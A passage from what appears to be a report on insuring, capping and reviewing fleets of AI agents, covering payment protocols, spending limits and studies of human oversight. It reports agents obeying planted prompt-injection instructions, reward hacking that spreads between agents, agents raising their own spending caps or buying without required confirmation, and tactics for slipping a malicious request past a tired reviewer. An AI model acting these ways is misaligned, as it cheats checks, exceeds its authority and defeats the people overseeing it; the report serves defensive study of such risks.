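Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, estimate the loss an insurer might have to cover for a whole job instead of a single action. The estimate uses information about the customer, the task and the agent's tool calls. In one of their examples, an agent repairs some code and then updates a live database. Eight of its ten actions change nothing and add no risk. The update alone raises the estimated chance of failure from 6% to 23%. A rule requiring review above 15% would have stopped the agent just before the update.

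In a simulated set of customers, a single premium for everyone differed from the expected loss by $17,700 per job on average. Basing the premium on the customer, the task and the agent's actions reduced the error to $569. Under the single premium, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job. This would give them a reason to leave, and their departure would raise the premium for those who remained.

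Accurate prices didn't prevent any losses, because a premium only determines who pays. Xu and colleagues also used the same estimates on 1,000 real records of coding agents to decide which jobs to review. Reviewing 19% of the jobs cut the average loss in the worst 5% of jobs by 72%, to about $3,100. A simpler rule, which intervened whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool, affected 26% of jobs and left that average at about $5,000.

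The dollar amounts in these results are estimates, not observed losses. The coding records are real, but fixed rules assigned a value to what was at stake, based partly on public incidents. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 resulting labels unchanged, which suggests the rules are reasonable but can't confirm the amounts. The results are better evidence of which policy works best than of how much it saves.

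Each job in this study also has only one agent. Xu and colleagues do explain why insuring many agents may not spread the risk. Suppose a faulty model update affects every agent with probability q. If an agent's expected loss is a on a normal day and b on a day with a faulty update, then the variance of the average loss per agent approaches

q(1 − q)(b − a)²

as the number of agents grows. It would approach zero if the losses were independent. With q = 1%, a = $100 and b = $5,000, the standard deviation stays at about $490 per agent however many agents the insurer covers. On the bad day, a thousand agents cost about $5 million. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers would need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or public support for such events.

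### How similarly agents behave

These warnings matter only if agents act together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for evidence of this in 38,452 records of agents from two public benchmarks. In τ-bench, agents handle simulated customer requests. AgentDojo tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

About 22% of the agents' tool calls were external actions. In τ-bench, the external action taken was much easier to predict from the task than from the individual agent. In AgentDojo, when agents with different jobs encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same external action. The lowest share for any instruction was 48%.

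The τ-bench result is not very surprising, since agents asked to cancel an order should cancel it. The AgentDojo result is more worrying, because the agents' own jobs gave them no shared reason to act. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that correlated behaviour is the common case, but benchmarks can show only how agents respond after receiving the same message. How often agents in a real fleet receive the same message depends on what they read. This is far more likely for fifty agents that share an inbox than for fifty that each work from a separate folder.

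Using different models might seem a good way to reduce the risk. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested this by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and true value, then measured how similar the rest was. If each model's remaining behaviour has variance σ² and the average correlation between them is ρ, the average of N models has variance

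(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. In their data, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Adding agents could therefore remove only about half of the variance, and fifty agents would remove almost all of that half.

More capable models behaved more alike, and pairs from the same company did not differ significantly in similarity from pairs from different companies. A company that buys its agents from several suppliers may therefore get less protection than it expects. However, the comparison covered only seven models, which make 21 pairs, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether the same is true outside finance.

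Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. In a simulated market, prices followed true values more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. But when every agent received the same false commentary claiming that shares were overvalued, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Evidence on whether agents copy one another in markets is also mixed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when that was profitable, but passed up most of these opportunities.

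### When one agent's misconduct spreads

Agents can also influence one another without an outside trigger. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded to get a passing score. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. Their instructions were not to game the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

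In the experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated when they could see a shared record in which a teammate's cheat was labeled "accepted". A company with fifty agents that relied on the test of agents working alone would plan for three or four to cheat. If all fifty could see one accepted cheat and behaved as in the experiment, 47 would cheat. Charges based on tests of single agents could therefore be far too low.

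Rejecting the cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Many enforcement points log refused requests. Other agents may learn to cheat by reading that log, so it seems sensible to deny them access. Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading.

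The effect also spread through larger groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the behaviour didn't always last.

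Most of these results come from a single OpenAI model, and the response varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was shown the same accepted cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The study is strong evidence that misconduct can be correlated within a fleet, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real use or how much harm it does. Cheating to pass a faulty test is also quite different from making an improper payment, which some models may be much less likely to copy.

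### How well agents ration what they have

The simulated purchasing agents kept proposing orders at the same rate no matter how little of the budget was left. Real agents can see a balance and plan around it, so they might save some of the budget for important work.

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models six problems to solve with one shared budget of tokens or tool actions. The budget was 20% or 80% of what each model normally used. The researchers also ran each problem separately with budgets of different sizes, so they could work out afterwards the best way to have divided the shared budget.

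The best division of the budget, worked out in hindsight, beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. With tools and the smaller budget, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved an average of 1.8 of six abstract reasoning problems, while the best division would have solved 4.9. No agent could be expected to match a division chosen in hindsight, but with the larger budget and no tools, even an equal split would have beaten the model's own division for at least three of the six models.

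Models often made the mistake of using too much of their budget on the first problem. Without tools and with the smaller budget, they used between 21% and 53% of their output on it, while an equal split would have been 17%. More capable models were not consistently better at avoiding this. Making models look briefly at every problem before using more of the budget on any of them improved the coding results of all three models tested, and raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 2.6 to 4.1, but it made some of the mathematics and reasoning results worse.

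Agents might be more careful with a budget that represents possible losses than with a token budget, since running out of tokens harms nobody. They could also be less careful, because fifty agents that can all see a shared balance running down have a reason to place their orders before the others do. An owner who wants some of the budget to last until the afternoon can reserve part of it at the enforcement point, so that keeping it doesn't depend on the agents' judgement.

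### From a simulated fleet to a real one

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose the size of the orders, the length of the burst and the recovery rates themselves. They point out that this makes the budget look safer than it might be in practice, because a real company would have to estimate its charges. The simulation also makes the budget look more restrictive than it might be, because it never returned any of the charge for cancelled orders. Their accounting software took under three millionths of a second per order, but they ran it on one computer, without saving records to disk or recovering from a crash.

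The hardest thing to estimate is how agents behave under a shared trigger, such as a price alert. The researchers could simulate the same bad day 300 times, whereas a company would need more than a year to collect 300 trading days, and most of them would be calm. If its agents placed 100,000 orders in that time but received only three price alerts, it would have three observations of how the fleet behaves in an alert. The company could use the other orders to estimate ordinary recovery rates, but they would be almost no help in estimating recovery when every supplier is under pressure.

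A company could learn part of this by sending a false alert to copies of its agents while the enforcement point blocks every order. This rehearsal would show how many agents try to buy and how quickly, but not how much money the company would get back. The best evidence for that might be the company's own records of cancelled orders from earlier price spikes, when people did the buying.

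## Limits placed on agents in commercial use

A company that wants to cap its agents' spending can now buy the controls instead of building them. Payment companies publish rules and sell controls for purchases by agents, and software companies sell similar controls for what agents spend on AI models and cloud computing. These companies' documents are good evidence of what each limit covers and who enforces it. There is much less evidence of how well the limits work, and most of it comes from a few incidents.

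### How Google's payment protocol limits a purchase

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, is now developing it as a standard. AP2 lets a user approve limits in advance and leave an agent to find something to buy. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an agent told to buy two concert tickets as soon as they become available, for no more than $1,000.

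The limits are in a mandate, a digitally signed document that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. An open mandate sets conditions for future purchases, and a closed mandate covers one particular purchase. The documentation includes sample mandates for a $199 pair of trainers, with a maximum payment of $200, one permitted shop and an expiry time one hour after signing. The purchase has six steps:

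1. The user describes the task, and the agent drafts two open mandates, one on what it may buy and one on how it may pay.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app with no AI model in it, shows the user both mandates. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the app signs them. The mandates name the agent's own key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The user leaves. The agent finds the trainers, and the shop signs a record of the items and the price.
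4. The agent uses its key to sign closed mandates for that purchase.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the payment details, compares the payment with the user's limits. If it complies, the provider releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop checks the items against the user's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the token matches the purchase. Both return signed receipts.

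AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary program code to make all these checks, even at a company that uses an AI model for other parts of the sale. This guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. A manipulated agent might still buy bad trainers for $199, but the checks would stop it from paying $2,000 for them.

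The agent can't raise the limit after the user has signed. But it writes the first draft, so a user who approves without reading could sign a limit that is far too high. AP2 also lets one company perform several or all of the roles, and the trusted surface can be part of the agent's own app. In that case, the user depends on the company to keep the model away from the code that shows and signs the mandate.

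### Keeping count under a mandate

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a limit on each payment and a budget for all payments under the same mandate. It can also limit how many payments the agent makes, how often and to whom. If the budget is $300 and the agent has spent $270, the credential provider must refuse a $50 payment.

The budget lasts as long as the mandate and doesn't reset at set intervals, so it works much like a cumulative limit. The user can start a new budget by signing another mandate, even if no one has reviewed the earlier purchases. Budgets also add up across active mandates, so five mandates with budgets of $200 each allow $1,000 of spending. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* recommends that agent software let users manage their active mandates and keep each one short.

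A budget works only if whoever checks it knows about every earlier payment. A mandate can list several ways to pay, such as a card and a bank transfer service. If different companies provide them and don't share a running total, the agent could spend the whole budget through each one. Some products don't enforce the total yet. FARIGATE, which checks AP2 mandates, records the budget as evidence but lists enforcement as a future feature.

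A related weakness is that an agent could use a single-purchase mandate more than once. For example, it could take the $200 mandate to checkout twice and buy two pairs of trainers for $398. Under AP2, the agent's software is not supposed to sign a second purchase unless it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Credential providers may refuse the second purchase but don't have to. The protection therefore depends partly on the agent's software, and it fails if the agent can get hold of its signing key and bypass that software.

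Confusion over units could also make a limit ineffective. AP2 defines the maximum payment in cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. If one company wrote $100 as 10,000 cents and another read the figure as dollars, the agent could spend $10,000 in a single payment.

### Visa's rules for companies that offer agents

Visa places duties on the companies whose agents make the payments. Its public rulebook has included provisions on agents since April 2026, when Mastercard's still had none, according to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework to 18 April.

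According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, a company that lets users buy things through an agent must register with Visa, verify that each instruction came from the user, enforce limits that match what the user allowed, and keep records of each transaction. The user therefore sets the limits, and the company must enforce them before the agent pays.

Whether the agent could change the limit depends on how that company builds its system. Visa also has a protocol for identifying agents to shops. FBT Gibbons reports that the protocol rejects a payment outside the user's limits before it goes to the bank for approval. Visa leaves proprietary information and some security details out of its public rules, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the controls.

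Stripe and OpenAI's own protocol, which FBT Gibbons also describes, is narrower. It gives the agent a payment token that works only at one shop and for the total of one basket. The AI model never receives the card number, so it can't use the card anywhere else. This is a strong per-action limit, but something else has to limit how many tokens the agent can get.

When an agent makes a bad purchase within its limit, who bears the loss can depend on how the user paid. Goodwin explains that under US rules for bank account payments, a customer who gives an agent access has generally authorised its payments, even those the customer didn't intend. Credit card customers can dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and the shop usually bears the loss. A user paying by debit card therefore has more reason to set a low limit than one paying by credit card.

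Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets all the user's stated conditions but leaves the passenger only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. No price limit would catch this mistake. Goodwin recommends that companies pause for confirmation when a shop or amount is unusual, but a cheap ticket from a familiar airline might not look unusual.

### Wallets for payments that nobody can reverse

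Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, created x402 so that software could pay websites automatically. When an agent requests data, the website replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, and the website provides the data.

Stablecoin payments made through x402 have no equivalent of a card chargeback. FBT Gibbons notes that the companies that issue stablecoins can often freeze money, but usually do so only at the request of a court or the police. An owner who is willing to lose $100 and expects to recover half the value of bad card purchases could therefore allow $200 of card payments, but only $100 through x402.

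Fireblocks, which holds digital money for companies, sells controls for agents that make payments with it. The agent doesn't have the key to the money and has to ask Fireblocks to sign each payment. Before signing, Fireblocks can check the payment against a maximum amount, an hourly or daily spending limit, and a list of permitted recipients. It can also require a person to approve large payments in a phone app.

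The agent also can't spend more than its wallet holds. Suppose a company tops the wallet up to $50 every Monday and caps spending at $20 a day. A faulty agent could spend $20 on Monday, $20 on Tuesday and $10 on Wednesday, then nothing until the next top-up. Somebody has to check the payments before each top-up, or the agent could lose another $50 every week.

Fireblocks warns that its agent software has no spending limit of its own. By default, the software checks that the wallet has enough money, and if it does, the wallet pays whatever the website charges unless the company using the software has set a rule against it. Fireblocks recommends that two people approve any change to the rules. It also suggests a separate wallet for each agent or team, which stops one faulty agent from spending another's money, although the company could still lose the combined balance of all the wallets.

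| System | Limits | Who checks | When | Can the agent change them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate | Each payment, total, number, timing and recipients | Credential provider; the shop checks the items | Before releasing the payment token | No, but it drafts the mandate that the user signs |
| Visa's rules | Whatever the user has allowed | The company offering the agent | Before the payment | Depends on that company's system |
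| Fireblocks wallet for x402 | Balance, each payment, hourly or daily total, and recipients | Fireblocks | Before signing the payment | Not if changes need approval from people |

### When every payment is valid but the total is too high

In *SoK*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) survey systems that let agents pay one another using blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. They argue that these systems mostly judge payments one at a time, so an agent can exceed what its owner intended by repeating, splitting or carefully timing payments that are each valid. Several agents working together could do the same while each stays within its own rules.

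This argument is based on how the systems work, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often the problem occurs. It also applies to some controls more than others. Their survey lists wallets that can enforce a cumulative limit, which stops both repetition and splitting, as in the simulated purchasing fleet. A daily cap or a cap on a single wallet gives less protection.

A spending limit also doesn't verify that the agent received anything for its money. Zhang and colleagues point out that an x402 payment counts as complete once the blockchain records it, even if the website then sends the wrong data or none. An agent that keeps retrying at 10 cents an attempt could empty a $50 wallet with 500 valid payments and get nothing in return.

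Spending limits also need to count payments scheduled for later. Dakota, another payment service, counts a scheduled payment as soon as the agent sets it up, but against the budget for the month when it is due. With a limit of $1,000 a month, an agent could in one afternoon schedule $12,000 of payments for the coming year, unless another rule limited how far ahead it could schedule them. The owner would at least have time to notice most of those payments before the money left.

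### Limits on what agents spend on AI models

Running an agent also costs money, because companies usually pay for AI models by the token. The usual control is a monthly cap on an API key, the password that lets a program use a model. Microsoft argues that companies should instead cap spending on each run, meaning everything the agent and its sub-agents do to complete one task.

Suppose 40 agents share a key with a $1,000 monthly cap. On the second day of the month, one of them gets stuck in a loop and spends $900, leaving the other 39 with $100 between them for the rest of the month. A cap of $2 per run would have stopped the faulty agent much sooner and left $998 for the others.

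Three products in Microsoft's own comparison can block requests once a budget runs out, so Microsoft goes too far when it claims that a budget cap can't stop a runaway agent because the total is known only afterwards. A cap on each run doesn't limit the number of runs, so an agent that starts 500 runs at $2 each can still spend $1,000. A company needs that cap to contain a single failure, but it also needs a cap on the total in case there are many.

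Microsoft built a system called TokenOps to enforce a budget for each run, but its first version had a bug. In a run with a $2 budget, one agent did research and a second summarised the results. The agents ran as separate programs that each kept their own count, so together they could spend $4. This version passed every test Microsoft ran at the time. Microsoft fixed the bug by giving both agents one shared ledger.

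Like a payment card, TokenOps now has a lower limit as well as an upper one. At about 80% of the budget, it switches the agent to a cheaper model and instructs it to answer with the information it already has. If the next request could cost more than the remaining budget, TokenOps lowers the maximum answer length or stops the run until a person restarts it.

The strictest setting checks the shared ledger before every request. The default is faster because it checks a local copy and updates the ledger after the request, but spending can exceed the limit before it is counted.

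In 27 test runs, TokenOps reduced the average cost from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. Microsoft was testing its own product on a small sample, and the result doesn't show whether the cheaper runs gave equally good answers. TokenOps tracks spending and can't check whether an answer is correct.

### A cloud bill of $6,531

TokenOps would also have missed the best-documented recent case of an agent overspending, because the agent spent the money on servers. Waxell's *AI Agent Cost Controls* (2026) retells the case from a write-up by Lan Tian, who runs part of DN42, a hobbyist computer network. On 9 May 2026, an account presenting itself as an AI agent asked to join DN42 to index the network.

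About a day later, the agent's operator shut it down because of charges on a credit card. An hour after that, someone emailed the network's members to report a $6,531.30 bill from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and ask for donations. The operator later explained that the agent had repeatedly set up the same group of servers and other services. AWS reduced the bill to $1,894, or 29% of the original charge.

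The amounts come from the operator, who was asking for donations and so had a reason to make the loss sound large. The account is still useful evidence of how someone noticed the problem. No limit stopped the agent, and the first effective warning came from the card. Nobody has established whether the operator had set up any AWS alerts.

An alert might not have arrived much sooner. According to Waxell, AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. If the agent spent evenly over 24 hours, it spent about $272 an hour, or nearly $3,300 in a 12-hour gap. AWS also warns that costs can keep rising after an alert goes out.

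AWS offers hard limits. A company can cap the number of servers in an account or forbid an agent from starting any, and AWS checks these rules when the agent makes the request. It can also block new servers automatically once spending reaches a set amount, but this relies on delayed billing data. Blocking new servers doesn't switch off the ones already running. A server that costs $2 an hour and starts at six on Friday evening will cost $126 by nine on Monday morning, so a limit should include the cost of running each server until somebody can turn it off.

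Waxell sells a system that checks agents' tool calls before they take effect, so it benefits from making billing alerts look inadequate. But it discloses gaps in its own product. Its budget control counts the cost of AI models but not cloud bills, and it only monitors spending until the customer installs another component. An agent with its own AWS password can bypass Waxell.

### Eggs for $31, and who gives approval

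A much smaller incident shows why some purchases need an approval step as well as a cap. As Denton recounts in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a Washington Post journalist found that OpenAI's Operator agent had spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. The total included a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip.

A $50 limit would have allowed this purchase. A $30 limit would have stopped it only if the limit covered the fees and tip as well as the eggs. The missing control was the confirmation that Operator was supposed to request but didn't. If the payment service had required the journalist's approval before releasing the money, the purchase would have failed no matter what the agent did.

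The approval also has to come from a person. In November 2026, Jungco reported in *AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits* that researchers had found that some agents could raise their own spending caps. Requests to raise a cap therefore need to go through a channel that the agent can't read or operate. For example, if an agent manages its owner's email, a code sent to that inbox can't confirm that the owner approved the higher cap.

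### Missing loss figures

Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were making live purchases from independent shops in Europe. Payment companies could therefore begin to measure how much money agents lose under these limits, but no loss rate appears to be public. The owner of an agent has no figure comparable to the approval rates that shops can use to guide their limits on stored offline payments.

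A useful figure would have to include bad purchases that stayed within the limit, such as the flight with the impossible connection, and how much money users recovered. It would also need to include how many good purchases the limits blocked, because a low loss rate would mean little if the agents could hardly buy anything.

Early results could easily make agents look more reliable than they are. If agents made 1,000 purchases and none went wrong, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, so it doesn't cover a single trigger that makes many purchases fail together.

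Records kept by different companies may also be hard to combine. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using access that the user granted weeks earlier. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. Anyone measuring losses from the shop's or payment service's records would count the purchase as a success.

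AP2's signed mandates could help connect such records, but Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do, but it wouldn't expressly require different companies' records to link up.

### Capping agents' access to money

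So far, owners and companies have chosen their own limits for agents. In September 2025, Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, proposed on the bank's staff blog that authorities could impose some too. His suggestions include registering wallets that agents control, capping the number or value of their payments, and flagging unusual activity. Authorities could also prepare powers to cut agents off from the payment system in an emergency. People's own accounts would keep working as they do now.

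Denton argues that controlling agents through their payments is practical because payments are easy to count and pass through a small number of banks and card networks. Governments already use these companies to enforce sanctions and anti-money-laundering rules. The controls would also be easy to relax if agents turned out to be safer than expected.

Authorities would first have to know which payments come from agents. An agent that uses its owner's card in a web browser may look like the owner. Banks can spot some of these payments because, FBT Gibbons reports, their security checks detect purchases from data centres with no typing or screen activity. But the caps would give some owners a reason to disguise their agents. A cap on each wallet would also need a rule against opening more wallets.

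Cryptocurrency is a more direct way around the caps, because an agent can hold it without a bank. Denton replies that most important economic activity still uses ordinary money, and that authorities can monitor the exchanges where people convert between ordinary money and cryptocurrency. He also expects a few large exchanges and stablecoin companies to dominate, which would let authorities intervene at those companies.

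That answer is strongest when an agent has to convert its money. If it earns stablecoins from one website and spends them on another through x402, it may never need an exchange. Stablecoin companies could still freeze its wallet, but they currently do this too slowly to cap each payment. Freezing would work better as an emergency stop once someone had identified the wallet.

Denton also claims that AI systems without access to money can't act at a meaningful scale in today's economy, but an agent can do a lot with access that its owner has already paid for. The agent that ran up the AWS bill may never have made a payment itself, since it only had to start servers on an account linked to somebody's card. Even with a spending cap of zero, an agent with an employee's passwords could delete a company's shared files or send its customer list to a stranger.

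## What later review can detect and undo

If an agent deletes a shared file on Friday evening, its owner may not review the record until Monday. That review helps only if the owner can tell what went wrong and can still fix it. Most studies of how well reviewers detect problems tested approval before an action took effect. The evidence on undoing actions comes from tests of recovery software, largely on simulated work.

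### What an action log needs

After an offline card payment, the shop's bank and the customer's bank each hold a record of the amount. If the two records disagree, somebody has to find out why. The customer also gets a statement and has a reason to challenge any payment that looks wrong. An AI agent's action log often has no second record to compare it with. Its entries don't add up to a balance, and a stranger who receives a mistaken email may never complain.

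Amounts can also agree when the action was wrong. Suppose a company asks an agent to buy ten office chairs for up to £1,500. The log and the bank both show a payment of £1,400, but the agent bought dining chairs. To reconcile actions as well as payments, the company needs a log that the agent can't edit, a link from each action to its authorisation, and a way to compare the result with what the company wanted.

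*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes one way to detect changes to a log. Each entry has a hash, a short code that the software computes from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the owner has to keep the latest hash somewhere else. If the owner saves it there every hour, a rewrite of yesterday's entries will show, but a rewrite of the last few minutes may not.

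An unaltered log can still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing it in both directions with a record that the agent doesn't write. For email, that record could be the mail server's list of sent messages. A message that appears only on the server's list reveals a gap in the log, and one that appears only in the log may never have been sent. The comparison would not detect an action that bypassed both records.

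Each entry also needs enough detail for a reviewer to reconstruct what the agent did. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that falls short because it records a database call but not the query or the data returned. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the instruction behind each action, the permissions in force, who delegated them, and any approval, so that a reviewer can trace the action to its authority. Such a log needs protection because it can contain personal data and details of access rights. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a record marked "verified" should state who checked it, on what evidence, and how separate the checker was from the agent.

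Comparing the result with the intention is harder, because the problem may not be visible in any single entry. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from and what the user said at the start.

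The researchers' software gives each new file the history of everything the agent read to make it. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they used it to block actions, the share of cases in which one agent did something forbidden fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### How much reviewers notice

Hossain and colleagues also asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The volunteers made 960 decisions in total, each using one of four displays.

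| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but people with a complete log still approved about a third of the forbidden requests. The further gain from the summary could be due to chance. Real reviewers might do worse, since it would be rare for half of what they check to be wrong.

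Many people stop checking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

People who write their own rules for an AI agent may be no more careful when they review the requests those rules refer to them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions one by one approved 40.3% of those that went beyond its task. Participants who first wrote a policy approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that the policy referred to them. The two groups didn't see the same mix of requests, so the comparison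 can't show that writing a policy caused the difference.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from real work. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

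The agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They found that the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. If an agent's actions take effect before review, a longer wait delays the detection of even those mistakes the reviewer eventually finds.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) modelled what happens when a reviewer gets tired. Turan chose 125 difficult actions by coding agents and labelled them by hand, judging that 83 needed approval or a block. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score. The simulated system let low-scoring actions through and sent the rest to a reviewer.

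If the reviewer has already checked m actions and can check K before tiring, the chance of catching the next dangerous one is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, m − K)).

With K = 25, the reviewer catches everything at first, 60% after 45 checks, and 20% after 65. Sending more actions to the reviewer means the system approves fewer by mistake, but it also tires the reviewer sooner.

| Checks before tiring | Share of actions to send for the best result | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
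|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious request among harmless ones. When K was 25 and the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless requests gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When the system sent only 26%, the attacker needed more than about 100 harmless requests to have any chance.

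Turan did not test human reviewers. The finding that too much review is harmful follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and the percentages depend on a small set of hard cases. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers by taking a break. The model is therefore a reason for a company to measure how its own reviewers tire, but it doesn't provide figures the company can adopt.

Even alert reviewers may disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the actions in three different roles, and the labels agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The model labeled 87 actions safe in the "pragmatic" role and 45 in the "cautious" role. The roles stood in for human reviewers, who might agree with each other more or less than the roles did.

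Decades of research on older forms of automation, reviewed by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the fatigue assumption plausible. People tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, lose track of a system that rarely needs them, and lose the skill to judge work they no longer do themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the operator is least prepared when the machine fails.

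Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies in a position paper but don't test how well they work with agents. The remedies include shifts, enforced breaks, reviewing related actions together, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the agent's output. A company can also plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results. But the count helps anyone setting limits estimate how many errors a reviewer will catch, which is otherwise hard to know.

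### When reviewers renew limits without checking

A cumulative limit restricts the total loss only if the reviewer refuses to renew it when something is wrong. Write C for the limit and q for the chance that a review catches a faulty agent. If the agent loses C in every interval, it loses C before the first review, another C if that review misses the fault, and so on. The average total is

C × (1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …) = C / q.

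With a £500 limit, the average loss is £500 if reviews always catch the fault, £1,000 if they catch it half the time and £5,000 if they catch it one time in ten. If reviewers approve everything, q is zero and the total loss is unlimited. The cumulative limit then works only as a rate limit of £500 per interval, like the daily limit that let New York credit union members keep withdrawing. The formula also assumes that each review is equally likely to catch the fault, even if earlier reviews missed it. A reviewer who doesn't recognise a mistake on Monday may well miss it again on Tuesday, which would make the average loss larger than the formula predicts.

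The number of careful reviews available therefore limits how much a fleet can safely spend. Suppose a reviewer can do 180 careful reviews a day. That takes just under two hours at 38.6 seconds each, the median review time with a full log in Hossain and colleagues' study. The reviewer looks after fifty agents, each with a £500 limit and purchases that average £10.

If every agent uses its whole limit each day, the fleet makes 2,500 purchases. Checking them all with the same care would take nearly 27 hours. A two-hour review would leave less than three seconds for each purchase, so the reviewer would in practice be renewing £25,000 of daily spending limits without checking how the agents had used them.

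One solution is to restore the agent's spending limit only by the value of the purchases someone has checked. If the reviewer checks 12 purchases worth £120, the agent gets £120 back. The fleet can then spend about £1,800 a day, because that is the value of 180 purchases. To let it spend more, the company has to pay for more reviewing or accept more risk.

The other solution is to check a random sample, as card terminals do when they send random payments to the bank. The reviewer could check three random purchases from each agent and use the remaining 30 reviews for the largest ones. If half of an agent's 50 purchases are bad, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one. If the reviewer misses a third of the bad purchases they check, the chance of catching the agent falls to about 71%. The agent would lose £250 a day, or about £350 on average before a review stopped it.

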